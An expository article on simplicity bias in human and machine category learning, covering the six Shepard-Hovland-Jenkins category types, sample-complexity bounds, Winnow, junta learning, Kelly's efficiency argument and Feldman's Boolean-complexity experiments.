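# Simplicity bias in hypothesis search and the preference for few features

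## Features, rules and the size of the search

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learner to favour simple hypotheses over complicated ones that fit the evidence equally well. Psychologists have studied it in category learning, where a person sees labelled objects and has to find the rule behind the labels. In a typical experiment, a shape appears on a screen, the participant says whether it belongs to category A or B, and the computer gives the right answer. This repeats until the participant stops making mistakes or the session ends. Simplicity can mean several things here, but the most studied is the number of features the learner has to compare.

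A feature is a respect in which objects can differ, such as colour or size (many psychologists say "dimension"), and each state it can take, such as black or large, is a value. A hypothesis is a candidate rule that assigns every possible object to a category, including objects the learner has never seen. A feature is relevant if the learner must know its value to classify every object correctly. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give a medical example in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*: if every patient with both a fever and a rash has a certain disease, with or without a headache, a doctor who knows about the fever and the rash can ignore the headache.

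Examples alone rarely settle which hypothesis is right. For example, a learner might be given eight objects, one for each combination of shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small), and told that exactly four belong to a category. After the learner sees that the large black square and the small black square are members, fifteen categories still fit. Two of them depend on one feature ("the black ones", "the squares"), one depends on two ("black squares and white triangles"), and the other twelve depend on all three. If the large black triangle is also a member, five categories remain, and only "the black ones" depends on fewer than three features. Most people would feel that the answer is now obvious, but they have no logical reason to prefer it to the other four.

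Whatever makes learners prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the examples equally well is an inductive bias. Gordon and Desjardins, writing about machine learning, start from Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". The term does not imply error. A learner without any such bias could not generalise beyond the examples.

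Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, who gave people choices among exactly these sets of fifteen and five categories, express the bias as a prior probability P(h), the weight a learner gives to hypothesis h before seeing any data d. Bayes' rule then gives the weight afterwards. Because all the candidate categories have four members, each one that fits makes the examples equally probable, and the rule reduces to

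P(h | d) = P(h) / (sum of P(h′) over every hypothesis h′ that fits d).

The examples rule out some hypotheses but don't change the relative odds of those that remain. If a learner initially thought "the black ones" ten times as likely as a three-feature hypothesis, and the examples rule out neither, it is still ten times as likely. Griffiths and colleagues point out that such a prior may come from biological constraints, a general liking for simplicity, experience in the domain, or a mixture of these.

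A bias can also be an order of search. A learner may try one-feature rules first just because they are easier to try, without believing that they are more probable. This learner and one who does believe it both have a few-feature bias, and both would answer "the black ones" on the three black examples. This is one reason the explanations for the bias are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

### How fast the possibilities grow

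N two-valued features can describe 2^N different objects, since each new feature doubles the number. A hypothesis either puts each object in the category or leaves it out, so each object doubles the number of hypotheses, giving 2^(2^N) in total. The number of one-feature rules grows far more slowly and is only 2N, because either value of each feature can define the category.

| Two-valued features | Possible objects | Ways to split them | One-feature rules |
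|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 | 20 |
| 16 | 65,536 | about 10^19,728 | 32 |

Of the 256 splits for three features, two ignore every feature, by putting all the objects in or all of them out, and six use only one. Any pair of features has four combinations of values, which can be split in 16 ways. Two of those splits ignore both features and four use only one, which leaves ten that use both. There are three possible pairs, so 30 hypotheses use exactly two features. The remaining 218, or 85 percent, need all three. This share grows as features are added, and with four features it is above 98 percent.

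In *Do Additional Features Help or Hurt Category Learning?*, Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues connect this growth with the curse of dimensionality, in which a fixed number of examples covers a smaller share of the possible objects as features are added. Everyday categories have many features, yet children learn them, often from a few examples. Nobody learns them by checking 10^19,728 hypotheses one by one, though a person could check thirty-two one-feature rules in an afternoon.

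### Six ways to split eight objects

Much of the evidence on few-feature bias comes from a small set of problems that the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins introduced in 1961. Each problem divides eight objects, which vary on three two-valued features, into two categories of four. There are 70 ways to do this, but most have the same logical structure as another. For example, separating squares from triangles has the same structure as separating black objects from white ones. If the eight objects are placed at the corners of a cube, with one feature along each direction, two splits have the same structure when turning or mirroring the cube changes one into the other. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996) explain in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* that by this test the 70 splits reduce to six types.

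*Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) illustrates the types with squares and triangles that are black or white and large or small. The table uses the same objects, and its last column gives the number that a learner would classify correctly with the best one-feature rule.

| Type | Members of category A | Relevant features | Splits of this type | Best one-feature rule |
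|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The squares | 1 | 6 | 8 of 8 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 2 | 6 | 4 of 8 |
| III | Small black objects and large squares | 3 | 24 | 6 of 8 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the values large, black and square | 3 | 8 | 6 of 8 |
| V | The squares, except that the small white triangle takes the place of the small white square | 3 | 24 | 6 of 8 |
| VI | Large black square, large white triangle, small white square, small black triangle | 3 | 2 | 4 of 8 |

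Type I is a one-feature rule. In Type II, size is irrelevant, but the learner has to consider shape and colour together. Neither helps alone, because half of the squares and half of the black objects are in category A. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or".

Types III, IV and V all have three relevant features, but Nosofsky and colleagues describe each as a single feature plus an exception. In each type, a learner could classify six objects correctly with the rule "squares in A, triangles in B" and memorise the two exceptions. The types differ in how many one-feature rules work this well. Type V has only one, based on shape. Type III has two, since "black in A, white in B" also gets six objects right, and Type IV has three, one for each feature.

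In Type IV, an object gets one point each for being large, black and square, and belongs to category A if it has two or more points. Nosofsky and Palmeri describe such categories as linearly separable, meaning that a single flat cut through the cube divides one from the other. Of the six types, only I and IV allow this. Type IV is also a small family resemblance category, one whose members share many typical features, none of which is decisive, much as most birds fly, sing and are small.

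In the remaining type, Type VI, changing any one feature of any object moves it to the other category. A rule for this type in terms of shape, colour and size amounts to a list of the category's members.

The number of relevant features is one for Type I, two for Type II and three for the other four types, but this count is crude because it treats those four alike. In Type III, a learner who checks size first needs only one more feature to classify any given object, colour if the object is small and shape if it is large. In Type VI, the learner needs all three features for every object. How hard people find the six types is a separate question and depends partly on what the features are.

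### Features that are easy to pull apart, and features that are not

This counting assumes that a learner can look at one feature and ignore the others. Psychologists call this selective attention, which means giving some features more weight than others when judging or learning. It is easy with shape and colour, which Nosofsky and Palmeri call separable features because they stay distinct in the mind when they occur together. Integral features, such as the hue, brightness and saturation of a colour, blend into a whole that people find hard to separate. People can attend to brightness alone to some degree, but much less efficiently than to shape. According to Algom and Fitousi's *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, the accepted definition of the distinction comes from the psychologist Wendell Garner.

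The six types can be built from both kinds of feature. Nosofsky and Palmeri used eight colour patches that differed in hue, brightness and saturation, so a Type I problem might ask people to put the brighter patches in one category, whatever their hue. As a written rule, this is as simple as "squares in A". But a learner who sees eight shades of purple, without separating them into hue, brightness and saturation, may not see it as a one-feature rule. A bias toward few features therefore applies to the features the learner perceives, which may differ from the ones the experimenter used to define the rule.

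### What "features first" can mean

Researchers who say that people start with features may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

RULEX (short for "rule plus exception"), a computer model of category learning, proposes an order in which people try hypotheses. *Analyzing the RULEX model of category learning* (Navarro, 2005) describes a simulated learner that begins with one-feature rules and drops each at its first mistake. Suppose it learns that a large black square belongs to category A and adopts the rule "squares belong to A". If it then sees a small white square that belongs to B, it permanently discards the shape rule and tries colour or size next. After every one-feature rule has failed, it considers rules that are merely good enough, or rules that combine two features. If it settles on one of these, it then memorises the exceptions.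 If none works well enough, it memorises individual objects without a rule. The process can take dozens of trials.

Wills, Inkster and Milton (2015), in *Combination or Differentiation?*, contrast two theories of how a person categorizes an object, a decision that often takes less than a second. In Combination Theory, the person starts with separate features and combines them if time and effort allow. In Differentiation Theory, the person starts with an undivided whole and needs time to break it into features. When an object resembles one category in three features and another category in the fourth, Combination Theory predicts that time pressure will lead to more decisions based on a single feature, while Differentiation Theory predicts more decisions based on overall similarity.

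Wills and colleagues link this to the order in which people test hypotheses, suggesting that if combining features takes effort, people may well start with one-feature hypotheses because these take less. That is an added assumption, since a person could take in each object as a whole and still spend the first twenty trials wondering whether shape is what matters.

The remaining claim comes from research on reward, where people choose between objects and find out whether the choice paid off. In object-based learning, a person keeps a separate estimate of value for each whole object. In feature-based learning, they keep an estimate for each value of each feature, such as "red" or "crispy", and combine these to judge an object, even a fruit they have never tasted. One bite of a red, crispy apple changes the estimates for both red and crispy. If objects have m features with n values each, feature-based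 learning requires m × n estimates instead of n^m. Four features with four values each require 16 estimates instead of 256, but two features with two values each require four either way.

Feature-based learning has less to do with few features than its name suggests, since the learner updates the values of all features in parallel. It ignores how features interact. Suppose the objects in category A bring a reward and the others bring none. In a Type II problem, half of the black objects bring a reward, as do half of the white ones, half of the squares and half of the triangles, so adding up feature values doesn't help the learner predict the reward. In a Type IV problem, adding them up ranks every rewarded object above every unrewarded one, although all three features are relevant. A learner who tests rules in order of the number of features would solve Type II, which depends on two features,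 before Type IV. Evidence that people learn the value of features before the value of objects is therefore weak support for the idea that they prefer hypotheses with few features.

### Four explanations

Four explanations of the few-feature bias each have some supporters. According to the statistical explanation, so few hypotheses have few features that a learner who favours them can settle on one from fewer examples, with less risk of fitting a coincidence. According to the second, learners look for the shortest formula that picks out the category, and fewer features usually make the formula shorter. According to the third, limited attention and memory force people to test one feature at a time. According to the fourth, learners adjust associations or attention a little after each example instead of searching through rules, and this gradual learning picks up simple patterns sooner.

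These accounts are partly compatible, since a habit that began as a way to save effort could also be statistically sound. But the statistical argument implies that a learner with unlimited memory would also show the bias, and the argument from limited capacity does not. The accounts also disagree about what makes a hypothesis simple. Counting relevant features makes Types III and VI equally simple, but their shortest descriptions differ greatly in length. Finally, the accounts differ on whether the learner holds a rule in mind at all. Someone who tests rules should change behaviour abruptly when a rule fails, while someone whose associations shift gradually should improve smoothly.

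## The statistical case for few features

A wrong hypothesis can fit a handful of examples by luck, and the more hypotheses a learner considers, the more likely it is that at least one wrong one will. This is the core of the statistical argument for a short list of hypotheses, such as the one-feature rules.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) made the argument exact in *Occam's razor*. They used a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and that Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The learner receives correctly labelled objects drawn at random from an unknown source, and has to find a hypothesis that does well on further objects from the same source. Some objects may be too rare to appear among the examples, so the learner has to accept a small error ε, the share of future objects that the hypothesis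 gets wrong. The examples may also be unrepresentative by chance, so the learner has to accept a small probability δ that the error exceeds ε.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose a learner fixes a list of H hypotheses in advance, one of which is correct, and after m examples picks any hypothesis on the list that fits them all. A hypothesis is bad if its error is above ε. A bad hypothesis fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 0.1, a hypothesis with error just above 0.1 fits ten examples about a third of the time, and 106 examples about once in 70,000.

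The list may contain many bad hypotheses, but never more than H. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so the probability that any bad hypothesis survives is at most

H(1 − ε)^m.

Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), where e is about 2.718, this is at most He^(−εm). The learner wants it to be no larger than δ, and taking logarithms gives

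m ≥ (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ)).

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no bad hypothesis is left, in which case the learner can pick any of the remaining ones. Servedio credits the result to Blumer and colleagues, and the chapter *Occam's Razor* in Kearns and Vazirani's textbook gives essentially this proof.

The table applies the formula to objects with 1,000 two-valued features, for a learner who wants a 95 percent chance of an error below 10 percent.

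| Hypotheses on the list | How many | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature rules | 2,000 | 106 |
| Rules on at most two features | about 8 million | 189 |
| Rules on at most three features | about 42.5 billion | 275 |
| All hypotheses | 2^(2^1000) | more than there are different objects |

The two middle rows use a formula from *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026). The formula adds up the 2^(2^k) splits for every set of k features, up to the largest k allowed. This slightly overcounts the rules, because "the black ones" is counted again for every pair of features that includes colour. Without the repeats, there are about 5 million rules on at most two features, and 185 examples are enough.

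Considering one feature instead of two makes the list of hypotheses 4,000 times shorter, but it reduces the number of examples needed by less than half, because that number depends on the logarithm of H. Considering few features instead of all of them reduces it far more. In the last row, where the learner considers every feature, the formula gives more than 2^1000 examples, which exceeds the number of possible objects.

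By this reckoning, the number of examples a learner needs grows slowly with the number of irrelevant features and quickly with the number of relevant ones. If the number of features doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, a learner who considers rules on at most two of them needs about 14 more examples. But a learner who allows for ten relevant features out of 1,000 needs about 7,700 examples in total. About 540 of those are needed to identify the ten features, and nearly all the rest to learn how to label the 1,024 combinations of their values.

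These numbers of examples are sufficient, but they don't measure how fast anyone learns. The guarantee has to hold for every source of objects, including those where two features nearly always agree. If each feature were an independent coin flip, every new example would eliminate about half of the wrong one-feature rules, and 16 examples would be enough to identify the right rule out of 2,000 with 95 percent probability. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that such guarantees are often too pessimistic for real problems, where the strangest sources can be ruled out. Real learners can also be much slower than the formula allows, because it assumes that they remember every example and can find a hypothesis that fits them all. A person facing 2,000 candidate rules might well fail to do this.

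A learner who doesn't know how many features matter can hedge. Give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), fixed in advance, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The same proof then shows that a hypothesis that fits all the examples is safe to accept once their number reaches

(1/ε)(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)).

If a learner spreads half of the weight over the one-feature rules and a quarter over the rules on at most two features, a one-feature rule needs 113 examples instead of 106, and a two-feature rule needs 203 instead of 189. The remaining quarter can go to more complicated rules. Under the statistical argument, a learner can therefore consider complicated hypotheses as long as it requires more evidence before accepting them. The weights resemble a Bayesian learner's prior probabilities, but the guarantee holds even if they don't reflect the learner's beliefs.

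### Learning from mistakes

In most experiments on category learning, participants have to guess from the first trial, and experimenters count their errors. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), the computer scientist Nick Littlestone studied the same situation mathematically. He asked how many mistakes a learner will make in the worst case, if an opponent can choose the objects and their order.

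The halving algorithm is one way to limit the number of mistakes. The learner keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the examples so far and classifies each new object by majority vote. If the majority is wrong, the learner removes the hypotheses that voted with it, which are at least half of the list. A list of H hypotheses can therefore lead to at most log₂ H mistakes, which is 10 for the one-feature rules on 1,000 features, 22 for rules on at most two features, and 35 for rules on at most three. The algorithm's bias toward few features comes entirely from the list it starts with. It is impractical for long lists because it has to check every remaining hypothesis for each new object.

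Littlestone's main result was an algorithm that needs much less computation, which he named Winnow because it separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. Its simplest version learns categories defined by having at least one of k features, such as "anything striped or spiky". Each of the n features has a weight, which starts at 1. To classify an object, the algorithm adds up the weights of the object's features and puts it in the category if the total is above n/2. It changes the weights only after a mistake. If it wrongly left an object out, it doubles the weights of that object's features. If it wrongly let an object in, it sets those weights to zero.

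Here is a run with eight features, in which an object belongs to the category if it has feature 1. The threshold is 4.

| Features of the object | Total weight | Guess | Correct answer | Weights of features 1 to 8 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | out | in | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | in | out | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 4, 6 | 3 | out | in | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 |
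| 1, 5 | 4 | out | in | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 |

After these four mistakes, Winnow classifies all 256 possible objects correctly. Any object with feature 1 has a total of at least 8, and any object without it has at most 4. Features 6, 7 and 8 still have some weight, but too little to change any classification.

Littlestone proved that this version makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes, which is eight in the example. The weight of a relevant feature never falls, because an object that Winnow wrongly includes has none of the relevant features. Each time Winnow wrongly excludes an object, at least one relevant weight doubles. No weight can double more than log₂ n times before it exceeds the threshold by itself, so there can be at most k log₂ n wrong exclusions. The total weight starts at n, grows by at most n/2 with each wrong exclusion, and falls by at least n/2 with each wrong inclusion,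 so there can be at most two more wrong inclusions than wrong exclusions.

The Perceptron, from the 1950s, also adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. After a mistake, it changes the weights of the features present by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, whereas Winnow multiplies them. Kivinen and Warmuth (1995), in *The Perceptron algorithm vs. Winnow*, compared the two on the kind of category in the example. Winnow makes at most on the order of k log n mistakes, while the best upper limit they knew for the Perceptron was on the order of kn. They also showed that an opponent can force a Perceptron whose weights start at zero to make n − k + 1 mistakes. With three relevant features out of 1,024, the Perceptron can be forced to make 1,022 mistakes, while Winnow makes at most 62.

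The opponent forces this many mistakes by picking objects so different from each other that what the Perceptron learns from one doesn't affect its guess about the next. But Kivinen and Warmuth found that the Perceptron's mistakes also came close to n on random objects. The Perceptron did better than Winnow in some of their experiments where many features were relevant and each object had only a few features. So Winnow's advantage depends on how many features matter. Winnow also shows that a few-feature bias doesn't require a search through rules. It never tests a hypothesis or counts features, and favours few features only because of how it adjusts its weights.

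In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004), Andrew Ng reached a similar result for methods that learn from a fixed set of examples. Ng studied logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the object belongs to the category. Statisticians often add a penalty for large weights to avoid fitting coincidences. If the penalty is the sum of the weights' sizes, even a very small weight adds to it in proportion, so a feature that barely improves the fit ends up with a weight of exactly zero. If the penalty is the sum of their squares, a very small weight adds almost nothing, so irrelevant features tend to keep a little influence. Ng proved that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features under the first penalty, but in the worst case grows at least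 in proportion to that number under the second.

Ng's proof of the second part covers every rotation-invariant method, meaning one whose predictions stay the same when the features are replaced by mixtures of them, as when the axes of a graph are turned. Kivinen and Warmuth had already shown that the Perceptron has this property and that Winnow doesn't. A rotation-invariant learner treats no set of axes as special, so it can't prefer hypotheses that use few of them. People are in a similar position with integral features such as hue, brightness and saturation, so the statistical advantage of a few-feature bias should be hardest to obtain with such features.

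### Few examples, long searches

The guarantee for rules on few features assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits the data. As Servedio puts it, "consistent hypotheses are powerful, but they may be hard to come by".

Some rules with few features are easy to find. Kearns and Vazirani describe a method for rules that require several features at once, such as "red, round and soft". The learner starts with every possible requirement and strikes out any that a member of the category fails to meet. It then keeps the remaining requirement that excludes the most non-members, then the one that excludes the most of the non-members still left, and so on until almost all non-members are excluded. This works because each relevant feature excludes some non-members by itself. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of features in the true rule and to the logarithm of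 n, the total number of features.

In a Type II problem, where the category contains black squares and white triangles, neither relevant feature is useful by itself. With three features to consider, the learner can try all three pairs. With 1,000, there are 499,500 pairs, and checking features one at a time doesn't help the learner choose which pair to try first. The same problem can occur when more than two features are relevant. In Type VI, three are relevant, and knowing any two of them doesn't help the learner predict the category.

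Computer scientists call a rule that depends on at most k of n features a k-junta. The obvious way to find one is to try every set of k features and reject a set if two examples with the same values on those features have different labels. This takes about n^k steps. Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, review attempts to find faster methods when all objects are equally likely. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio were the first to improve on the obvious method, reducing the time to about n^(0.7k), and Gregory Valiant reduced it to about n^(0.6k) in 2012. For ten relevant features out of 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the obvious method takes 10^30 steps and Valiant's takes about 10^18.

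The survey *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (February 2026) still gave n^(0.6k) as the best known time for learning from ordinary random examples, although about 2^k log n examples contain enough information. Chandrasekaran and Klivans describe strong evidence that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. Part of the evidence comes from exclusive-or rules with some wrong labels. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) starts from the common but unproved assumption that no method can find the k relevant features of such a rule in much less than n^k time.

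If all the labels are correct, a computer can find an exclusive-or rule quickly by treating each example as an equation and solving the whole system. This method needs more data because the solution may use any number of the 1,000 features. The formula from the start of this section gives about 7,000 examples for exclusive-or rules on any number of features, and 220 for those on at most three. A learner can therefore use fewer examples if it searches longer. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) gives a fast algorithm for a family of such rules, but leaves open whether the number of examples it needs can depend on the size of the rule instead of on n.

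The difficulty also depends heavily on perfect balance. Suppose that 60 percent of the objects in a Type II problem are black, whatever their shape. A square is now a member 60 percent of the time and a triangle only 40 percent, so shape alone is informative. Adam Kalai and Shang-Hua Teng showed that small random imbalances like this almost always make the relevant features stand out individually, so a computer can find them in time that grows with 2^k and a fixed power of n. Chandrasekaran and Klivans extended this result to correlated features, which most real objects have. An irrelevant feature may then be correlated with a relevant one, so the learner has to compare objects that agree on the neighbouring features.

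If a search is unavoidable, it makes sense to begin with one-feature rules, even for a learner who doubts that one of them is right. Checking all 2,000 of them before the 8 million rules on two features makes the search only 0.025 percent longer, and if one of them is right, the search is thousands of times shorter. Starting with them shortens the search on average, compared with testing the whole list in random order, whenever the chance that the right rule is among them exceeds 1 in 4,000. The same reasoning supports testing rules on at most two features before those on three, because the 8 million rules on at most two features are only 0.02 percent of those on at most three. This is the best justification for a few-feature bias in the order of search, as opposed to a belief that the right rule has few features. It assumes that testing a rule takes the same time wherever it comes in the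 order, and that a failed rule has no lingering effects on the learner.

### Any short list would do

The main objection to this case for few features is that the proof depends only on the number of hypotheses, H, and on the learner fixing the list in advance, not on how many features each hypothesis uses. A learner could list 2,000 hypotheses that each depend on 900 features, and 106 examples would also be enough for that list, provided it included the right hypothesis.

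The objection is as old as the result: in a 1978 analysis of simplicity and credibility, quoted by Sterkenburg, the computer scientist Judea Pearl remarked that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", since any other set of hypotheses of the same size would have given the same guarantee. Pedro Domingos made a similar point about machine learning in 1999, as did the statistician Cosma Shalizi in the title of *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). In 2020, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann went further and described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses. Herrmann argued that it needs no more examples than an algorithm that considers only the simplest.

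Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the anti-Occam algorithm doesn't work as described. There may be no most complex hypotheses to start from, since any hypothesis can be described at ever greater length. More importantly, the learner has to make sure that the right hypothesis is on the list without knowing what it is. Simplicity has a natural lower limit, so a learner can start there and lengthen the list until something fits. With features, that means trying one, then two, then three. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that none of this shows that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They regard the preference for simplicity as a practical way to organise a search when the learner knows little, and accept that another ordering with a lower limit could in principle work.

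The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert made famous, make precise the point that a learner without bias can't generalise. No learner predicts the labels of unseen objects better than chance when its accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling the objects. The eight objects that vary in shape, colour and size provide an example. Suppose a learner knows that three of the four black objects belong to a category, and nothing else, not even how many members it has. There are 32 ways to label the remaining five objects, and the fourth black object is a member in 16 of them. If all 32 are equally likely, "the black ones" is no better a guess than "three of the black ones".

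So the bias helps only where few features suffice, or nearly suffice. In a Type II problem where all the objects are equally common, learners who consider only one-feature rules will be wrong half of the time, however many examples they see. Sterkenburg describes this as a trade-off between two sources of error. A short list of hypotheses makes it easier to find the best one on the list, but also makes it more likely that the best one isn't very good. On Sterkenburg's account, the mathematics justifies learners in preferring the shortest list that still takes account of what they already know about the problem. Tests on real data are needed to show how often one feature is enough in practice.

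Counting features also depends on what the learner treats as a feature. Someone who directly noticed whether an object was "matched" (a black square or a white triangle) or "mismatched" would find Type II a one-feature rule. For that learner, "the black ones" would be an exclusive-or rule, since the black objects are the matched squares and the mismatched triangles. The guarantee would be the same for both learners, but they would put different hypotheses on their short lists, and at most one of those lists might suit the problem.

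### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher of science, has argued that there is a reason to start with simple hypotheses that doesn't depend on the world being simple. Kelly doesn't accept the usual statistical argument as a defence of Occam's razor, partly because it concerns prediction, while scientists also want to know which theory is true. As Sterkenburg reports, Kelly points out that people act on their beliefs, and that their actions can change the conditions under which a hypothesis predicted well.

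*Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* explains the alternative as a game. One player makes up a law and gradually reveals information about it. The other guesses the law, may change the guess at any time, and wins by eventually settling on the right one. Many strategies win, including some roundabout ones, so Kelly compares them by how often the guesser has to take back a guess.

Suppose Anna and Ben are each guessing which features affect the labels of the objects they will meet. Shape alone explains all the labels so far. Anna answers "only shape", while Ben answers "shape and size", although no example has shown that size matters. The other player, who chooses the examples, keeps showing ones that shape alone explains. Because size may never matter, Ben has to drop it at some point or risk never reaching the truth. As soon as he does, the other player shows two squares that differ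 only in size and have different labels, so Ben has to return to his first answer. He has then changed his mind twice, while Anna has changed hers once on the same examples.

Ben changed his mind more often than Anna even though his first guess was correct. Two examples can prove that a feature matters, but no number of examples can rule out that a feature will matter later. A guesser who adds features only when the examples require it changes answers at most once for each feature that turns out to matter. A guesser who adds them earlier can be forced to change answers more often than that, however complicated the truth is.

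Kelly's conclusion is narrower than the usual reading of Occam's razor. Kelly compares strategies by their worst case among equally complicated truths. If the other player had shown the two squares at the start, Ben would never have had to change his mind. Kelly also assumes that the guesser is bound to reach the truth eventually, that the evidence contains no errors, and that a surprising example may arrive at any time or never. The conclusion doesn't help the guesser choose between two equally simple answers that fit. If every member so far is a black square and every non-member a white triangle, the strategy is to wait, while most people would probably pick shape or colour and see what happens.

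The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick objected in 2013 that the theorem gives no reason for confidence in what the simplest theory predicts. Anna is on the most direct route to the truth, but she doesn't know how far along she is, and her next classification may be wrong. That is a serious problem for someone deciding whether a mushroom is edible. The statistical guarantee covers the next classification, but only if the right hypothesis is on the list. Neither argument shows that the world is likely to be simple. Shalizi writes in *Occam's Razor* (2016) that nearly everyone prefers simpler theories, but it is "less plainly true" that the preference has anything to recommend it.

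## The case that learners seek the shortest description

The statistical argument favours a short list of hypotheses but leaves open which ones belong on it. A second explanation of the few-feature bias settles this by proposing that learners favour the hypothesis they can describe most briefly. On this view, the preference for few features is a by-product of the preference for brevity. The psychologist Jacob Feldman argues in *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* (2003) that people may infer the simplest category consistent with the examples they have seen. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi gave data compression a central role in cognition as a whole, and Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum helped turn the idea into a Bayesian model of rule learning.

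The usual measure of length is Boolean complexity, the number of feature mentions in the shortest logical formula that expresses a category using only "and", "or" and "not". "Black squares and black triangles" has four feature mentions, but it means the same as "black", so its complexity is 1. "Black squares and white triangles" also has four, and no rewording makes it shorter.

A formula must mention every relevant feature at least once, so Boolean complexity is never below the number of relevant features. But the two measures can rank categories differently. Suppose objects vary in size, colour, shape and whether they are striped or plain. "Large objects that are either black and square or white and striped" uses four features and has five mentions, while "large black squares and small white triangles" uses three features but has six mentions. Both formulas are as short as possible, and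 both pick out four of the sixteen objects. A learner who wants the shortest description should prefer the first category, while one who wants the fewest features should prefer the second.

### Forty-one kinds of amoeba

The main evidence comes from Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). Participants learned to recognise invented species of amoeba, whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Feldman used all 41 logically distinct kinds of category with three or four features and two to four members, which fall into six families.

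| Features | Members | Kinds of category | Participants | Study time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 6 (Types I to VI) | 27 | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 44 | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 45 | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 4 | 19 | 57 | 20 seconds |

For each species, one screen showed all the possible amoebas, with the members in the upper half and the rest in the lower half. After the study time, the amoebas appeared one at a time in random order, and participants pressed a button to say whether each belonged to the species. Feldman also ran a reversed version, with the larger group as the species, of every category except Types I to VI, whose two groups are the same size. This made 76 versions in all.

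Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. Participants also did better, by a roughly constant amount, when the species was the smaller group. Together, the two factors explained about half the variance in accuracy. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute almost 20 percent of the variance to the labelling, which leaves about 30 percent for complexity. In separate analyses of the six families that ignored the labelling, complexity explained between 37 and 98 percent of the variance.

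The effect of labelling may explain why people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square", as psychologists found in the 1960s. Because both formulas mention two features, many took this finding as a sign that logical complexity doesn't determine difficulty. Feldman points out that both rules separate one combination of colour and shape from the other three. The "and" rule labels the single combination as the category, and the "or" rule labels the three, so a preference for small categories would explain the difference.

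The experiment is limited as evidence that people favour some hypotheses over others. Participants saw every amoeba with its label, so only one category fitted and they had nothing to generalise. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), by Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, including Feldman, describes the result as being about how hard categories are to remember. People may remember compressible categories better without favouring them when several categories fit.

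### Formulas that were not the shortest

For Types I to VI, Feldman calculated complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. These values matched the order of difficulty that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had reported in 1961, with Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III to V about equally hard, and Type VI hardest. But finding the shortest formula is computationally hard, and Feldman used approximate methods such as factoring, so some of the formulas could be shorter.

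Type III is the clearest case. Let a′ stand for black, b′ for square and c′ for small, with a, b and c for the opposite values. If a plus sign means "or", the four members are

a′b′c′ + a′b′c + a′bc′ + ab′c.

Feldman reduced this to a′(bc)′ + ab′c, which has six mentions. But the first and third members differ only in shape, so a′c′ covers both. The second and fourth differ only in colour, so b′c covers both. The whole category is therefore

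a′c′ + b′c,

or "small black objects and large squares", which has four mentions. That is the same length as for Type II, so formula length no longer explains why people would find Type II easier than Type III. The number of relevant features, two against three, still does.

In *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* (2006), Vigo applied a procedure based on the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard way to minimise logical formulas, and found that the corrected complexity values fail to predict the order of the six types. Lafond, Lacouture and Mineau (2007) revised the complexity of 148 of the 253 categories in Feldman's 2003 catalogue and also found that the new values gave the wrong order. In their own experiments, participants used longer rules than necessary, of the kind that the RULEX model produces by trying single features first and then adding exceptions.

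The corrections weakened the overall trend less. In *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, Vigo (2009) reports that 9 of the 41 original values were too high. With the labelling held constant, the original values explained 45 percent of the variance in accuracy and the corrected ones 42 percent. Shorter formulas still tend to go with better memory, but the exact match with Types I to VI was an accident of the method.

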